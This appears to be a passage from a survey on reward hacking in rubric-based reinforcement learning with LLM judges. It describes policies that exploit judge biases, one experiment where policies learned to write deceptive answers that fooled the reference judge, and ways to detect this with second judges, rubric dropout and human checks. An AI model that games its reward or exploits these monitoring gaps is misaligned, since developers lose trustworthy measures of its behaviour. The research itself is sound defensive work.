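For the judge in the table, *J* starts at 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75, so each criterion's effective weight is three quarters of its written weight. In one experiment covered by the survey, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of mathematics questions still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% under correct rewards.

Errors tied to a feature of the answer can do far more damage. In another experiment, the reward accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy didn't learn to exploit the word when it got wrong answers accepted only half the time. False credit for C3 is therefore most dangerous when a particular wording reliably earns it.

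Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to find such a feature. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained a feature such as particular words or self-praise. The 4-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight runs, and never did in the other two.

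The policy tended to start exploiting a feature sooner when that feature often accompanied good answers early in training. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for the preferred words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. Headings and moral vocabulary probably accompany many good ethical answers, so a policy might exploit a judge's bias towards them early. This extrapolates from six runs, none of them about ethics.

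Agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide to these dangers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce scores from GPT-oss-120b. After this training, the gap in agreement with GPT-oss-120b between judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't was much smaller. But when the judges that didn't reason were used as rewards, the 120b model's scores for the resulting policies eventually fell while the policies' training rewards kept rising. Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe also trained a better policy than larger probes that matched the teacher more closely, which is another reason not to choose a judge by agreement alone.

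### Scoring the same answers twice

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a second judge to detect reward hacking as it happened. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against the same rubrics. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for these checks but not for every training answer.

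They tracked four quantities:

- the stronger judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected
- the reward on the training questions

In medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

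A large gap between the two judges' scores doesn't by itself indicate reward hacking, because a lenient judge scores everything higher. Calibration on anchor answers can correct a constant difference like this, but such a difference can't explain one judge's score falling while the other's rises. The stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy's style changes, so the answers themselves need checking. Yang and colleagues found that answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists with little content.

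The third quantity can look misleadingly small because it is a share of all criteria, including those that received no credit. At step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the criteria, and Sonnet rejected credits amounting to 41.5% of all criteria. By Sonnet's verdicts, then, 47% of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong (41.5/87.7). A developer should track the share of credits that are rejected, separately for each type of criterion, since a stable average could hide a rising error rate on criteria like C3.

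For an ethics rubric, checking one answer to each of 100 dilemmas would take about 2,300 verdicts, or $50 at GPT-5's price. Running this check 30 times over 600 training steps would cost about $1,500, roughly as much as one and a half training steps with GPT-5 as the judge. But Zhang and colleagues' small judge was trained with GPT-5 as its teacher, so finding the errors the two share requires a judge from another model family and, ideally, human judges as well.

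### Removing criteria at random

To make tricks harder to learn, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, but always kept at least three. They scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stayed fair. Evaluation always used the full rubric.

With half of the nurse's criteria removed, one step might count only C3, C4 and C6, and Answer A would beat B by 6 points to 5. Another might count only C1, C4 and C5, and B would win by 6 to 3. Let δ be the verdict on a criterion minus the group's average verdict, and let *u* be the answer's lead over its group, the sum of *w*δ over all criteria. If each criterion has an independent chance *f* of removal, the lead under the remaining criteria, *ũ*, has this mean and variance:

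$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three. With *f* at 0.5, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

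The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5, well above the score with dropout late in training. Saving the policy at each check therefore helps more than dropout alone, though a developer can do both.

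The medical gains may also be mostly noise. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, one run with 50% dropout averaged 26.2, but a repeat averaged 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Nearly every other setting was run only once. The science gains were larger. At 8 billion parameters, they were greatest on criteria about comparisons, limitations or impacts, which are closer to C3 than criteria about layout are.

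Overlapping criteria weaken the method, because a trick can still earn credit from any that remain. In the climbing rubric from *MoReBench*, three criteria reward much the same sentence about research and safety. Removing each criterion independently with 50% probability would remove all three in only one of every eight steps. Yang and colleagues' block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so it would remove all three in about half of the steps.

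Dropout is risky for a criterion like C6. In training steps that omit C6, a response that advises the nurse to deceive the patient loses no reward. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but didn't test it.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-oss-120b. They checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The wrong credits and wrong rejections below are shares of all verdicts on the untrained policy's answers. In the worked example at the start, wrong credits would be 12% and wrong rejections 2%.

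| Training judge and subject | Wrong credits | Wrong rejections | New credits that were wrong, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column covers criteria that the judge credited at one check but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, and they used the rubric's weights. New credits show what the policy has just learned to get the judge to accept, although they probably also include borderline criteria that the judge scores inconsistently. Under the weak medical judge, the share of new credits that were wrong also rose by about 25 points when the policy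 had 14 or 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

This difference barely showed in fixed tests against human experts. On medical answers, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the strong judge's credits that were counted as wrong may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

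The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the kinds of error were similar and barely changed during training. In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer hadn't stated or supported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic. A developer could write tests for all three kinds before training. The tests for C3 could include an answer that explains only the colleague's stake, one that leaves the connection implicit, and one that only discusses honesty.

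Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates how probable those same answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's rewards kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. Because Δ depends on the rubric, it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

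### A bad judge or an incomplete rubric

Training with a stronger judge didn't make the answers better overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

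About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and under 9% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. *MoReBench* may have a similar imbalance, since only about a tenth of its weight is negative. The judges without a rubric also had criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities and included a preference for a short, accurate answer over a long one with several errors, so part of the reversal reflects different priorities.

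If the training judge and a stronger judge apply the same rubric but their scores diverge, the problem is probably the training judge. If the stronger judge's scores rise during training when it uses the rubric but fall when it doesn't, the problem is probably the rubric or how it combines criteria. In the nurse's case, the judge needs correcting if it credits Answer B with C3, and the rubric needs a new criterion to cover future patients.

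### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found both kinds of failure in medical advice. Before training, 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria were credited by a judge from the training judge's family but rejected by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, that share was 44 to 46% in all three runs. The related judge also measured a drop of only 8 points in appropriateness, while DeepSeek measured a drop of 28. This gap is a reason to choose a reference judge from a different family than the training judge.

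When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. A developer who first checked at step 100 would have discovered the problem only after most of the decline had happened.

Their remedy, the protocol-level rubric, goes further than the groups of criteria described earlier. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for a question into two to five dimensions and writes a paragraph for each, stating what a good answer achieves and what would make an answer fail. The judge gives one verdict per dimension, and each dimension carries the combined weight of its criteria. In the nurse example, one dimension could require the answer to name both interests and connect them, and fail any answer that advises deception.

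Grouping changes which improvement pays. Suppose C1, C2 and C3 form a dimension worth 8 of the 14 points, and that the policy's chances of meeting them are independent. In the formula, *p* with a subscript is the chance of meeting a criterion, and *W* is the dimension's share of the total weight, here 8/14. The value of improving on C3 is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_3}=W\,p_1p_2$$

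If the policy already meets C1 and C2 90% of the time, raising its success on C3 by 10 percentage points adds 0.046 to the reward, compared with 0.021 under the ordinary sum. If it meets C3 only 20% of the time, the same improvement on C1 adds 0.010 instead of 0.021. These figures assume that the criteria are independent. In practice they aren't, because an answer that meets C3 must also meet C1 and C2, but this makes naming an interest without connecting it even less rewarding.

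A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 on appropriateness when trained with protocol-level rubrics, up from 26.0 with the ordinary sum but far below the untrained policy's 54.1. The reward still sums the dimensions, so extra material can earn points, and the trained policy's answers were about three times as long as the untrained policy's.

The paper disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics were incomplete, because regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised the ordinary sum from 26.0 to 34.2, and protocol-level rubrics from 36.8 to 43.1. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, although the added criterion covered much the same thing as the appropriateness test.

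For an ethics judge, this remedy has a drawback that the paper didn't study. Giving one verdict per dimension deliberately merges the criteria, so the developer can no longer tell whether the judge recognized C3. Someone would have to keep testing the original criteria separately.

### What a stronger judge cannot settle in ethics

A policy can learn to fool the reference judge too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained with small reasoning judges got very high scores from the reference judge, GPT-oss-120b, but they had learned to write deceptive answers that didn't do what the user asked. The answers also did well with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and one 8-billion-parameter policy ranked above several leading models in creative writing. The reference was less independent than it should have been, because GPT-oss-120b had supplied the small judges' training labels and both large judges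 came from OpenAI.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on questions with known answers outside ethics. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is:

$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong at once, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. A panel of three judges with equally correlated errors would count as about 1.7 independent votes.

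Ethical questions often have no known answer that could expose an error both judges share. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared people and models on 500 moral judgments and the reasons for them. The models often matched the majority's verdict but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. Two strong judges could therefore agree with people on most of the nurse's cases and still share a preference for certain kinds of reasons. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a small sample, that more capable models deviated further from the human baseline. A stronger judge may therefore reflect people's moral priorities less accurately, even if it follows instructions better.

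Strong judges can also disagree about what makes an answer good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two of them compare science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. For DeepSeek, the completeness of the trained policy's answers outweighed their length. There is a similar dispute over whether moral advice should cover every consideration or concentrate on the decisive one, and a third model's vote wouldn't resolve it.

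### How often people need to grade

No study has established how often people must grade an ethics policy. A workable minimum is before training, every 100 steps, and whenever the two judges diverge. The first checks should be closer together because the medical policy declined so early. At each check, people could grade 100 of the small judge's credits without knowing which step the answers came from. If 24% are wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%, so a sample of this size is enough to detect a rise to 44% but not a rise to 30%.

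About half of these credits should be ones the stronger judge also accepted, because only people can find the errors that both judges share. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer must weight each half by how common that kind of credit is overall. People should also grade some rejected criteria, since Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false credits and false rejections separately on the policy's own answers. Finally, people should read some whole answers without the rubric and look for faults it doesn't cover, such as the moral sycophancy that persisted in the moral argument experiment.

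Seven checks of 100 credits need 700 verdicts, or 1,400 if two experts grade each one. That is far fewer than the 7,176 pairs of expert verdicts in the *MoReBench* judge test. But these checks can only alert people to a problem. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a trusted source of rewards had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy still used the trick.

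### When to stop, relabel or replace the judge

The thresholds below are suggestions based on these results, and nobody has tested them as a set on an ethics judge.

| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The stronger judge's score stays below its peak for three checks in a row while the training reward rises | Stop and return to the policy saved at the peak |
| Wrong credits increase on a few criteria, and people confirm that they are wrong | Relabel recent answers on those criteria, retrain the small judge, and resume from the peak |
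| The errors return after relabelling, or affect most criteria | Replace the small judge |
| The small judge matches its teacher, but people reject the verdicts of both | Replace the teacher and relabel the training answers |
| Both judges' scores rise, but people reading without the rubric prefer earlier answers | Stop and revise the rubric or the way it combines criteria |
| Experts disagree with each other about a criterion | Rewrite the criterion or remove it from the reward |

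The first rule waits for three checks because a single low score can be chance. With checks every 20 steps, the delay wastes at most 60 steps of computing, since the developer returns to the saved policy anyway. But the run should stop at once if the policy starts giving serious advice to deceive or harm someone.

Relabelling can work well against a known trick. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining a judge on the tokens that had fooled it cut its average number of false credits during training from 655 to 42. But a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judge, so it has to pass the tests for separate criteria, effective weights and surface features again before training resumes.

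Deciding when to replace a judge is harder, because no accuracy figure guarantees safety. In another study in the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on real-world dilemmas and 69% of the time on dilemmas within a named theory. The first figure falls between the two ranges, and the second is well inside the lower one. Both measure agreement with a teacher rather than correctness, so they justify closer monitoring but don't prove that the judge will fail.

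Before anyone relies on the chosen policy's score, the developer should also have experts grade that policy on dilemmas that played no part in any of these decisions. Choosing the best of 30 saved policies on the same 100 dilemmas favors whichever one happened to do well on them.
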